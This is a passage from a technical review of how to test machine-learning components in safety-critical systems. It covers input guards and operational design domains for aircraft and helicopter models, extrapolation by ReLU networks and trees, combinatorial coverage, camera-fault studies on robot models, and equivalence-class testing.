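|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.2, 5,000 feet | Nominal for the model | Poor accuracy in some regions | The model meets its accuracy target | Monitor the regions where it is weak | Measure the error on take-offs that the model hasn't seen |
| Mach 0.4, 0 feet | Corner case for the model | Poor accuracy or malfunction | The model behaves correctly | Add training data; monitor extreme values | Test at the limit and just inside it |
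| Mach 0.4, −1,300 feet | Outlier for the model only | The model malfunctions | The constituent handles it without the model | Switch to another function | Check that nothing calls the model and that the other function's setting is correct |
| Mach 0.35, 20,000 feet | Outlier for the constituent | The constituent malfunctions | The subsystem handles it without the constituent | Detect the input and use the fallback | Check the alarm, the fallback's setting and the delay |
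| 20,000 feet scaled to 2,000 | Inlier | Wrong control setting | No such data in training | Compare two independent altitude readings | Put the scaling error into one of them and check for an alarm |
| Mach 0.3, 14,000 feet, in unusually warm air | Novelty | Wrong control setting | No such data in training | Add temperature to the ODD; limit the output | Vary temperature in simulation and compare the settings with correct ones |

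For the two outlier tests, testers can replace the trained model with a small program that records every call and always returns a setting that no real take-off would use. If that setting reaches the controls, the guard has let an invalid input through. With the real model in place, the same failure could go unnoticed, because the model might happen to return a reasonable setting for −1,300 feet.

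Replacing a bad input value, one of the measures in the paper, needs particular care. Suppose the altitude sensor fails while the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, and pre-processing keeps supplying the last good reading. The model keeps running, but after ten seconds its altitude input is 333 feet too low. An obvious fault has become something like an inlier, a value that is within every limit but no longer describes the aircraft. The requirement should therefore limit how long a replacement value may be used, and the tester should continue the fault beyond that time.

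The measures are weakest against novelties. Kaakai and colleagues concede that monitoring during flight may not detect them, since engineers who knew how to detect one would have added the relevant parameter to the ODD. A check on the output helps only if the wrong setting falls outside the permitted range. Most of the protection has to come from finding the missing parameters during design and studying outliers in service. For example, if cargo aircraft keep triggering the fallback at Mach 0.45, engineers can learn from the record of rejected inputs that the ODD is too narrow.

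Kaakai and colleagues don't measure how well any of this works. Their tables are examples, and they expect validation to come mainly from agreement within the committee and later from regulators. They report that engineers are applying the approach to collision avoidance, ending a flight safely in an emergency, and spacing aircraft that are about to land.

### Equivalence classes within the categories

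The categories divide an ODD more coarsely than equivalence classes do. Kaakai and colleagues note that engineers can combine the two, for instance by choosing an equivalence class among the nominal inputs that the model didn't see in training.

For example, the guard must bypass the model for every take-off below sea level, between −1,300 feet and zero, so these inputs form one class under a requirements-based relation. The tester then uses the categories to choose which members to test. Mach 0.2 at −600 feet is nominal for the constituent, Mach 0.4 at −600 feet is an edge case, and Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is a corner case. The tester adds −1 and 0 feet to check where the guard switches to the model.

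These tests still treat each input as a separate point. An aircraft that takes off at −500 feet and climbs at 2,000 feet per minute passes sea level after 15 seconds, and its inputs then move from the class that bypasses the model to the class that uses it. The limits alone don't determine whether the component should switch to the model during take-off. At an airport close to sea level, small fluctuations in the altitude reading could also make the component alternate between two functions, and the controls could jump each time. Engineers could require the component to use one function for the whole take-off. To test that requirement, the tester needs a sequence of altitude readings that crosses zero several times.

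Some invalid signals don't fit the categories. A missing altitude isn't a point on the envelope, so it is neither nominal nor an outlier unless the engineers make sensor health an ODD parameter. A stale reading resembles an inlier because the old value is within range but no longer correct. Testers who follow Kaakai and colleagues therefore still need the textbook method's list of signal faults.

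### What a model's accuracy figures take for granted

If other layers remove invalid inputs, engineers can set the model's accuracy target assuming its inputs are good. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does this for a neural network that detects "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The system examines twelve successive camera images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in fewer than two taxi operations out of 10,000. The paper uses these figures to calculate that the network may miss the sign in at most one image in ten.

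The derivation assumes that the camera works, that nothing corrupts or reorders the images on the way to the network, and that pre-processing adds nothing undesirable. It also treats misses in different images as independent. Under these assumptions, if the network misses one image in ten, it misses seven or more out of twelve in about one of every 20,000 taxi operations, which is well within the target.

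The paper doesn't consider a frozen camera, but we can estimate its effect from the paper's numbers. If the camera sends the same image twelve times, the network gives the same answer twelve times. If that image shows the sign, the chance of missing it rises 2,000-fold, to one in ten. If the camera froze before the sign came into view, the system misses the sign every time, however good the network is.

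Suppose this second kind of freeze happens in one taxi operation out of 1,000, and the system must still meet the same safety target. The network's own errors account for a quarter of the permitted misses. The remainder allows the guard to overlook 15% of the freezes, so it must catch at least 85%. An engineer can thus turn the assumption that the camera works into a measurable requirement for the guard.

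### A helicopter weight estimator

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research institute ONERA, describes a constituent with a guard of this kind. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators add up pessimistic values for the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. The new system uses flight data to estimate weight during take-off, for use in terrain warnings and maintenance planning.

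The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information from one step to the next. It receives 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at each of 25 time steps, for a total of 350 numbers. There are two steps per second, so the input covers about twelve seconds. Each parameter has limits that apply at every step, such as 0 to 6,000 metres for altitude.

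Valot and colleagues allow engineers to make the ODD narrower than the sensors' ranges, either because some region has too little data or because the model performs poorly there. A set of rules then checks whether each input is inside the ODD, and the constituent outputs "validity = True" if it is and "validity = False" if it isn't. A rule can combine conditions on several parameters, such as one being below a certain value while another is above some other value.

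This flag marks the output as unusable, whereas Kaakai and colleagues want to keep invalid input from reaching the model. Any system that uses the weight must therefore read the flag. A tester who sends an impossible speed should check that the flag changes to False and that the terrain-warning system ignores the weight. The warning system could then fall back on the pessimistic sum.

To test the code that scales the inputs and outputs, Valot and colleagues follow the tradition of DO-178C and use values inside the range, at its limits and outside it. An altitude of 3,000 metres should become 0.5, and 6,000 metres should become 1. The scaling formula correctly turns 6,600 metres into 1.1, but the flag should also be False. Their account of verification doesn't describe a test of the flag, although using the estimate safely depends on the flag.

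Testing the flag thoroughly, with one invalid class at a time, takes 701 tests for the 350 numbers. If the code applies the same limits at every time step, the tester can argue that the first, middle and last steps represent the others, which reduces the total to 85 tests. This argument depends on how the programmers wrote the loop, so the tester has to inspect the code first.

The paper also has a "robustness" requirement, but it covers only inputs within the specified ranges. For these inputs, no value calculated inside the network may exceed the range that its number format can hold. Valot and colleagues verify this with interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's internal values for a whole range of inputs at once. The requirement protects against numerical overflow, but meeting it isn't evidence about what happens when a speed sensor fails.

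On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, compared with a permitted 3%. Like the accuracy target for the sign detector, this figure applies only inside the ODD. Engineers can improve the figure by narrowing the ODD, but the crew then receives fewer estimates. In the extreme case, a flag that is always False would pass every test with an invalid input, so engineers also need to specify how often the flag must be True during ordinary take-offs. The paper's requirements for the constituent don't include such a minimum.

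Retraining the model may also require changes to the tests of the surrounding code. Valot and colleagues store the trained parameters separately from the code, so engineers can retrain the model without changing it. This supports the claim that those tests stay valid after retraining. But if engineers excluded a region of inputs because the old model was poor there, the new model may be poor somewhere else. The rules that set the flag would then have to change, and so would their tests.

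### Every output looks like a weight

The network's last step is a clamp, which replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 1 with 1. Post-processing then converts the result y′ into a weight:

weight = OEW + y′ × (MTOW − OEW),

where OEW is the operational empty weight (the helicopter with its crew but without fuel or payload) and MTOW is the maximum take-off weight. The output is therefore always a weight that the helicopter could have. Valot and colleagues use clamps to keep values within known ranges and don't discuss the effect on invalid inputs, so the following analysis isn't a finding of theirs.

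For a helicopter with an operational empty weight of 2,000 kilograms and a maximum weight of 4,000, the system gives 2,000 kilograms if a broken sensor drives the network's result to −7, and 4,000 if it drives the result to 9. If the broken sensor leads to a result of 0.6, the system gives 3,200, which looks like any other estimate. An estimate that is too low could be dangerous, because a heavier helicopter climbs more slowly and the terrain-warning system might use a climb rate that the aircraft can't reach.

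After the clamp, a test that checks only whether the weight is possible can't fail. Monitoring the output's range, which Kaakai and colleagues suggest as a measure against novelties, is equally useless there. Engineers could place the monitor before the clamp and set the flag to False for values such as −7 and 9, but the monitor would still accept 0.6.

The clamps can also hide a NaN. C's standard minimum and maximum functions ignore NaN when the other value is an ordinary number, so a clamp that uses them turns NaN into 1. Valot and colleagues put clamps inside the network as well as at its end, so a NaN could be replaced at an early step and not show up in the weight. The guard therefore has to check for NaN before the network runs.

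### Feet that arrive as metres

A unit error gets past the guard in a different way. This example is also analysis, not taken from the paper. Suppose the altitude sensor sends feet and the constituent treats the number as metres. At 3,000 feet, the model receives 3,000 divided by 6,000, or 0.5. The true altitude is 914 metres, so the model should receive 0.152. Both numbers are within the limits, so the guard doesn't detect the error.

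| True altitude | Number received | Value after scaling | Correct value | Range check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 metres | 200 | 0.033 | 0.010 | Accepts |
| 914 metres | 3,000 | 0.500 | 0.152 | Accepts |
| 1,829 metres | 6,000 | 1.000 | 0.305 | Accepts |
| 2,134 metres | 7,000 | 1.167 | 0.356 | Rejects |

The check catches the error only above 1,829 metres (6,000 feet). A tester who tries it at 7,000 feet will see the flag change to False and may conclude that the guard detects unit errors. A helicopter that operates near sea level could then fly for years with the wrong unit. Its weight estimates might not be obviously wrong either, because the size of their error depends on how much the network relies on altitude.

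Kaakai and colleagues would call this altitude an inlier, for which they suggest comparing inputs from different sources. If the guard compares the sensor's altitude with one from satellite navigation and permits a difference of 150 metres, an undetected error is at most 150 metres, or 0.025 on the model's scale. With the range check alone, it can reach 0.695. The comparison fails if both altitudes pass through the same faulty conversion, because the two wrong values then match. To find that fault, a tester has to introduce the unit error in the shared code, not in one sensor's message.

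Valot and colleagues also plan a learned detector for out-of-distribution inputs, which might flag an altitude of 3,000 metres that doesn't fit the other 13 parameters. The detector is outside the constituent and uses unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled answers. They note that the draft aviation standard doesn't yet cover this technique.

### How the aviation rules stand

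That draft is called ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE International, and the two organisations have postponed its publication. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and a presentation by ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date. The standard was therefore probably still a draft in early October 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the working group's documents, gives June 2027 as the date for a report with supporting information.

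The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Aviation has five software assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Engineers may apply the draft only up to level C, the level Valot and colleagues assume for their weight estimator. If a safety assessment puts a function at level A or B, engineers can't use the standard to justify a learned model for that function, however good the model's guard is.

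The presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE doesn't explain what the draft requires for robustness. Valot and colleagues, who worked with the 2025 consultation draft, describe a constituent's requirements as its ODD plus requirements for performance, stability and robustness. Their own robustness requirement covers only inputs within range, so their paper doesn't settle whether the standard will require tests with invalid inputs.

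EASA, the European regulator, is working on its own rules, and its concept paper offers guidance for companies seeking approval for systems that use machine learning. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that share decisions with them under human oversight. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (systems built from explicit rules and facts). The comment period ended on 12 August.

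EASA also published a formal regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in aviation and responds to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

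In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. The paper lists robustness testing as part of assuring an AI system and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". The question doesn't specify which part of the system must handle abnormal conditions, so an applicant could answer with tests of the guard and the fallback, tests of the model itself, or both.

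The limits of ED-324 matter more when choosing a guard. Engineers can already develop and test a range check or a comparison of two altitudes under DO-178C, because these are ordinary software. A detector that learns without labels is outside the scope of both standards for now, so a company that wants credit for one has to agree on the evidence separately with its regulator.

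## Third view: test the model itself outside its domain

An input guard protects a model only from inputs that the guard detects. A range check, for example, accepts most altitudes that are supplied in feet but read as metres, and Kaakai and colleagues concede that monitoring may miss an input that is unusual in a way the specification doesn't cover. Aircraft and vehicles also leave their ODDs, for instance when the weather changes during a trip. Some engineers therefore test how the model itself responds to such inputs.

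Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, give an example of a guard that accepts some inputs the model gets wrong. Their neural network for recognising stop signs missed 3.3% of the signs in ordinary images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. They then added a monitor that rejects images that cause unfamiliar patterns of activity inside the network. In the snowy images that the monitor accepted, the network still missed 7.9% of the signs, more than twice the rate without snow. The component's ODD covers all weather, so it included this snow even though the data did not.

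### The brittleness argument

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, connects out-of-distribution testing to the reliability targets of safety engineering. Lohn argues that neural networks fail far more often than safety-critical systems are allowed to, even within their normal limits, and that their accuracy tends to fall gradually beyond those limits. Both points dispute the common criticism that AI is brittle, meaning that it works well within certain limits and breaks easily beyond them.

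Many industries assign safety integrity levels to a system's functions, and each level corresponds roughly to a tolerable failure rate. In aviation, the rates range from one failure in 1,000 hours at level D to one in a billion hours at level A. For equipment used only occasionally, the general standard IEC 61508 counts failures per use, from one in 10 at its lowest level to one in 10,000 at its highest. Lohn admits that this simplifies the standards, and DO-178C warns that software errors can't be quantified in the same way as random hardware failures.

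The best image classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one image in 100. The least demanding of aviation's four failure rates allows one failure in 1,000 hours. A system that classifies ten images a second processes 36 million images in that time, so it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet that rate.

This calculation treats every misclassified image as a system failure. The "no entry" sign detector for taxiing aircraft is allowed to miss one image in ten because it combines results from twelve images. Lohn's figure is therefore too strict for such a system, but one in ten is too lenient when snow or a frozen camera spoils all twelve images at once.

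Lohn also argues that detecting out-of-distribution inputs isn't enough. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger. It has to swerve or stay on course, however strange the camera image is. If the car has no safe fallback, its engineers need to know how much worse the model's output becomes on such images.

To measure this, Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blur, noise and darkening, at ten strengths each, and gave them to five existing image classifiers. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, though the pattern varied. Many small obstructions reduced accuracy more than one large obstruction covering the same area. Lohn also cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that got 5.2% of words wrong in one set of clear read speech and 21.6% in real noisy recordings, compared with 5.8% and 11.8% for people. These results are weak evidence that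 models degrade much as people do, because Lohn didn't test people on the degraded photographs and the recogniser's training data may have included similar noise.

Lohn proposes sorting inputs into levels from "in-distribution" to "very far OOD" (out-of-distribution), estimating how often each level will occur, and setting a required accuracy for each. Suppose one input in 1,000 is far from the training data, and the model fails on half of these inputs but only one in 10,000 of the others. The distant inputs then cause about five-sixths of all failures, so a tester who ignored them would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about six.

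Later work has answered parts of this argument. The draft aviation standard limits learned models to level C and below, so they don't have to meet the strictest targets. Accuracy also doesn't always fall gradually. Sahu and Carlan tested a network that marks railway track in images, scoring how well the marked area overlapped the true one. Artificial fog lowered the score from 58% to 44%, but random noise lowered it to about 5%. Studies of sensor faults now measure effects on the whole system as well as the model's accuracy. They still don't provide the rate at which each fault occurs in service, which Lohn's calculation also requires.

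### What models do beyond their data

A model's output outside the range of its training data depends on how the model is built. Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is a series of straight pieces joined together, and the last piece continues indefinitely beyond the data.

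Suppose a model has to learn x² from examples between 0 and 1. A network with two ReLUs can compute

f(x) = 0.5 × max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5),

which equals x² exactly at 0, 0.5 and 1 and follows straight lines between these points. The last line has a slope of 1.5, so at x = 3 the network returns 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, although the true value is 9. A decision tree that splits the examples at 0.5 instead returns the average of each half. If the examples are evenly spread, this average is about 0.58 for the upper half, and the tree returns 0.58 for every larger x.

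| x | True value | ReLU network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.5 | 0.58 |

At x = −3 this network returns 0. If an engineer adds a third unit, −0.5 × max(0, −x), the output stays the same between 0 and 1 but becomes −1.5 at x = −3. No accuracy test within the domain can distinguish the two networks. Retraining can also change a model's behavior outside the domain without changing its test results inside it, so engineers need to repeat the tests outside the domain after each retraining.

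Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that training leads to straight-line behaviour under idealised conditions: an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network that learns in infinitely small steps. Take any direction v from the origin and a point x₀ = tv on it. As t grows,

f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) → β_v × h for any h > 0,

where β_v is a constant slope for that direction. The gap between the actual slope and β_v shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the data, and the straight part often began close to the training range.

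A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly if the target is a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that it will, given enough data, if the training examples extend in every direction from the origin. When they restricted the examples to some directions, the errors became much larger. The take-off model's inputs all lie between 0 and 1 after scaling, so none of its training examples lie in a negative direction. The proof therefore wouldn't cover this model even if the correct control setting were a linear function of altitude and Mach number.

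Outside the training data, a tree's prediction stays constant because each leaf stores a single value. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so its output is a weighted average of the training responses and can't go outside their range, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains. A range check on the output is therefore useless here, as it is after the clamp in the helicopter weight estimator. In *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), a random forest predicted the same radius for the planet TOI-163 b at every stellar temperature below 4,500 kelvin, even beyond the range of the data. The newer trees in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) replace the constant in each leaf with a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

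Other neural networks use sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 64 units on x² between −3 and 3, then tested them on inputs as far out as −6 and 6, where the true value is 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A ReLU network that kept the curve's slope at x = 3 would reach about 27 at x = 6.

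Engineers shouldn't predict a network's behaviour from one of its parts. A single GELU unit, a type common in language models, is flat on one side and rises on the other. But a network usually contains units facing both ways, so it rises on both sides. In one test by Rocha and colleagues, 14 of the 15 networks did so. At x = 200, their 64-unit network returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

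These results don't apply directly to cameras. Kang and colleagues, whose work Rocha and colleagues discuss, found that when networks take high-dimensional inputs, such as images, their outputs tend towards a constant as the inputs become stranger. This constant is close to the best single guess for the training data. A tester is less likely to suspect a plausible average than an extreme value, so they may need to compare outputs for several strange images to notice that the output barely changes.

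### How far a test lies from the training conditions

Lohn's levels require a measure of distance. A tester can compare altitudes by subtraction, but the pixel difference between two photographs is a poor indication of whether the situation is new. Combinatorial testing provides a measure based on attributes such as season, terrain and time of day.

Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate it with four animals:

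| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

The three attributes form three pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of twelve. Ten appear in the table, so its two-way coverage is 10/12, or 0.83. The two missing combinations are hairy animals that lay eggs and ocean animals that lay eggs.

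To compare a test set A with a training set B, the tester calculates what share of A's combinations are missing from B:

SDCC_t(A ∖ B) = |A_t ∖ B_t| / |A_t|.

SDCC stands for set difference combinatorial coverage, t is the number of attributes in each combination, and A_t is the set of combinations that appear in A. According to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), a value of 0 means that every combination in the test set also appears in the training data, and 1 means that none does. If the test set contains only a penguin (no hair, no live birth, ocean), one of its three pairs is new, so the value is 1/3. Each of the penguin's attributes appears in the training data, so checking the attributes one at a time would find nothing unusual.

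Lanus and Freeman report that a model trained on aircraft images from Southern California performed worse in Northern California, while a model trained in the north lost no performance in the south. The northern images also covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images covered of the northern pairs. In a related study, researchers retrained a model with a few images from its new environment and got higher accuracy by choosing images with missing combinations than by choosing the same number at random. One comparison between two regions is limited evidence that coverage can predict where a model will do worse.

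The coverage figure depends on which attributes the tester lists. Sahu and Carlan found that their railway images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the weather labels didn't include fog, and fog lowered the network's score by 14 percentage points. Listing irrelevant attributes also makes the figure misleading. Lanus and Freeman describe a way to find the relevant ones: leave one combination out of the training data, train a new model and check whether it does worse on that combination. In satellite images of aircraft, time of day mattered, but maximum viewing angle didn't.

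The measure also ignores how far a value lies outside the range and how often a combination occurs in the training data. If the tester groups altitudes into "permitted" and "too high", 15,001 feet and 50,000 feet count as equally new. A combination that appears in one training image counts as much as one that appears in 10,000. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) cites earlier work in which the usefulness of such measures varied greatly between data sets. These measures are more reliable for choosing what to test next than for predicting a failure rate.

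### Defect-based testing

Once testers can see which conditions are missing, they still have to choose which ones to test. Defect-based testing starts from a known type of fault and looks for inputs that reveal it. In conventional software, a tester who suspects division by zero chooses inputs that make a divisor zero. Sahu and Carlan adapt this to learned models in four steps:

1. Choose a way of measuring or changing the data, and identify the type of defect it can reveal.
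2. Measure the existing test data and, if they fall short of the target, collect or generate more.
3. Run the model on the new data. If it performs worse than before, the new data are useful tests.
4. Repeat with another measure to find other types of defect.

For the stop-sign network, the coverage measure showed that the tests lacked snow, and adding it raised the share of missed stop signs to 32.6%. The second method used an algorithm to make small changes to images of other signs, meant to mislead the network, and the network labelled 25.8% of the altered images as stop signs. The third method generated images that produced patterns of activity inside the network that the tests had not covered, and the network missed 98.3% of the stop signs in these images.

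The third step needs a safeguard, because a test that makes the model fail isn't necessarily a good one. Even the best network would miss a stop sign in a completely black image. Sahu and Carlan accept that engineers must check whether artificial inputs could occur in the ODD. The 98.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about road safety until someone establishes what the generated images correspond to. A black image is useful, however, for testing what the vehicle does next.

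### Robots with black and frozen cameras

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated camera faults on robot arms controlled by π0.5 and GR00T, two learned models that receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Each robot had one camera that viewed the scene and another on its wrist. The faulty camera either sent only black images or kept repeating the image from the moment the fault began. Only one camera failed at a time, either at the start of the task or after the gripper had closed. The researchers also trained versions of both models without proprioception, the input that gives the position of the robot's arm and gripper.

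The table shows results for π0.5 with proprioception and a fault from the beginning. Each row covers 150 attempts.

| Fault | Task completed | Moved another object by over 2 cm | Sustained force above 100 newtons | Exceeded a joint's speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
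| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

The robot usually failed its task with either fault, but a frozen camera was far more dangerous because the robot's commands eventually stopped matching the normal ones. For the first second after the wrist camera froze, the commanded directions were almost the same as with a working camera, so a test that stopped then would have missed the problem. From about two and a half seconds, they bore almost no relation to the normal directions.

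Black images were worse than frozen ones in how often π0.5 dropped objects. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, the model dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 2.0% when the camera froze. Without proprioception, the drop rate with black images rose to 28.7%.

Suh and colleagues repeated some tests with π0.5 on a real robot, which had to put a block in a bowl. The robot succeeded in all ten trials when both cameras worked, nine when the scene camera's image was black, five when that image was frozen, and none when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes with the black image, the robot touched something it shouldn't have. The simulation results come from one training run per version, so retraining could change them.

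The researchers also tried to make the models more tolerant. Replacing the network's internal representation of a black scene image with an average from its training data raised the success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%. But the robot also disturbed other objects in 13.3% of attempts, up from 6.7%, which a test that measured only task success would have missed.

An invalid input can also be harmless. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested another robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, by fully corrupting the arm position that the model received. Its success rate stayed at 97%, apparently because the model located the arm in the camera images. Introducing 2-centimetre position errors into the separate controller that moves the joints reduced success from 96% to 47%. The model's position input may still matter when a camera also fails. For π0.5, removing that input reduced success from 23.3% to 12.7% when the scene camera's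 image was black.

Other researchers have tested more kinds of fault. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes a fault that shuffles some sensor readings in time, so that normal values appear in abnormal combinations. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo driving system with simulated faults, using 16 types for cameras and eight for LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers. They counted a collision or other violation only if the car drove the same scenario safely without the fault. More than 60% of the violations they found also occurred in tests with a real vehicle.

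### The objection from missing requirements

Engineers who rely on a guard respond that nobody can verify behaviour that no requirement covers. The take-off model has no requirement for 20,000 feet, so the tester can't say whether its output passed. Lanus and Freeman note that testers need bounded requirements, but people often choose AI because they want it to cope with conditions they didn't foresee.

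The reply is right about the model's output. A success rate of 21.3% with a black camera image is neither a pass nor a fail unless somebody has set a target. The reply is less convincing about the system, because some requirements hold for every input. For example, if a robot must never press on anything with more than 100 newtons, the tests with a frozen camera found violations without anyone having to define the correct movement.

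Measurements without a pass mark can also help engineers specify the guard. The results for π0.5 suggest that its guard should stop the arm within about a second of the camera freezing, before the movements diverge. A black image can change the movements immediately, so the guard would have to react faster, especially when the robot is holding something it could drop. Testing only the guard would give engineers no basis for choosing these limits.

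The same engineers also object that good results outside the ODD may lead people to use the system there. An operator who hears that the real robot succeeded in nine of ten trials with a black scene-camera image may decide to keep using it until a technician arrives. But nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 98%, and two of those successes involved unwanted contact. The risk of such use is a good reason to keep these results out of the evidence for approval and to extend the ODD only with new requirements, data and tests, but it doesn't justify leaving a hazard unmeasured.

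A better argument for testing the guard first is that tests of a range check stay valid when engineers retrain the model, whereas tests of the model outside its domain have to be repeated. Software can reduce that work. The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, records the settings and random numbers used to corrupt each image, so engineers can recreate exactly the same faults for the new model. Even so, if a simple check reliably catches a missing altitude and the fallback is safe, testing the model's response to that fault adds little. Testing the model is more useful for faults that the guard may miss, such as snow or a wrong unit, and for systems that have to keep moving when their sensors fail.

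## Does one test speak for its whole class?

A tester who sends an altitude of 20,000 feet to the take-off component and skips 21,000 assumes that both tests would have the same result. Partition testing justifies this assumption with the uniformity hypothesis. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) explains that, under this hypothesis, testers must keep dividing the inputs until any two tests from a class are equally suitable for detecting a given error. A range check can meet this condition because one written rule covers both altitudes, but a neural network has no written rule for altitudes above 15,000 feet, so the tester needs another reason to expect the same result from both tests.

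### One code path, or far too many

If a program runs a network's arithmetic without branches, Cantone's same-path relation puts all inputs, valid and invalid, in one class, so a single test would cover them all. But code paths reveal little about a network. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code of every network in the study but activated at most 34% of the units, and at most 1.5% in three networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

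A tester can look for branches inside the network instead. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero, which a programmer could write as an if-statement, so each unit can be treated as a branch. The units that are on for a given input form its activation pattern. *The Space Between* (2025) defines a similar equivalence relation for ReLU networks. Since each unit can be on or off, n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 18 quintillion for 64 units.

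Most of these patterns never occur if the model has few inputs. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the number for a single layer of m units with n inputs, provided that the weights have no special coincidences:

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m. For a take-off model with two inputs and 64 units, this gives 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 patterns. A tester could manage that many tests. But if a layer has at least as many inputs as units, all 2ᵐ patterns occur. A layer of 64 units that received the 350 numbers of the helicopter weight estimator would have all 18 quintillion.

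Even one test for each pattern isn't enough. Within a pattern the network computes a single linear function, but its output can still range from harmless to dangerous. In the two-unit network that approximates x², both units are on for every x above 0.5, but the network passes a test at x = 1 and badly fails one at x = 10.

Linearity helps if the requirement is a limit on the output. A linear function over a bounded region with flat sides takes its highest and lowest values at the corners, so testing the corners shows whether the whole region meets the limit. With one input, the region is an interval and needs two tests, but with 14 inputs, a box-shaped region has 16,384 corners to test. The outermost regions are unbounded, so the tester also has to decide where the invalid class ends.

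### Believed equivalence

Engineers can also start with a guess and correct it when a test contradicts it. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, call such a guess a believed equivalence. Experts first choose categories, such as day or night, and vehicle ahead or no vehicle ahead. Every input has exactly one value in each category, and inputs with the same values form a class. The belief holds for a set of tests if any two of them, x₁ and x₂, in the same class satisfy

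evl(x₁, f(x₁)) = evl(x₂, f(x₂)),

where f is the network and evl is a function that evaluates its output, for instance by checking whether it detected the vehicle. The condition covers only the tests that engineers have already run.

A new test can contradict the belief that one test represents its whole class. Cheng and Yan imagine a white lorry in heavy snow that the network misses, although it detects the vehicles in other images of the same class. If the engineers consider the network wrong, they change it. If they accept its behaviour, they change the classes, either by splitting an existing value ("vehicle" into "white vehicle" and "other vehicle") or by adding a category such as snow. Adding a category that contains only the new test always makes the classes consistent again, but the tester learns nothing from it about other inputs.

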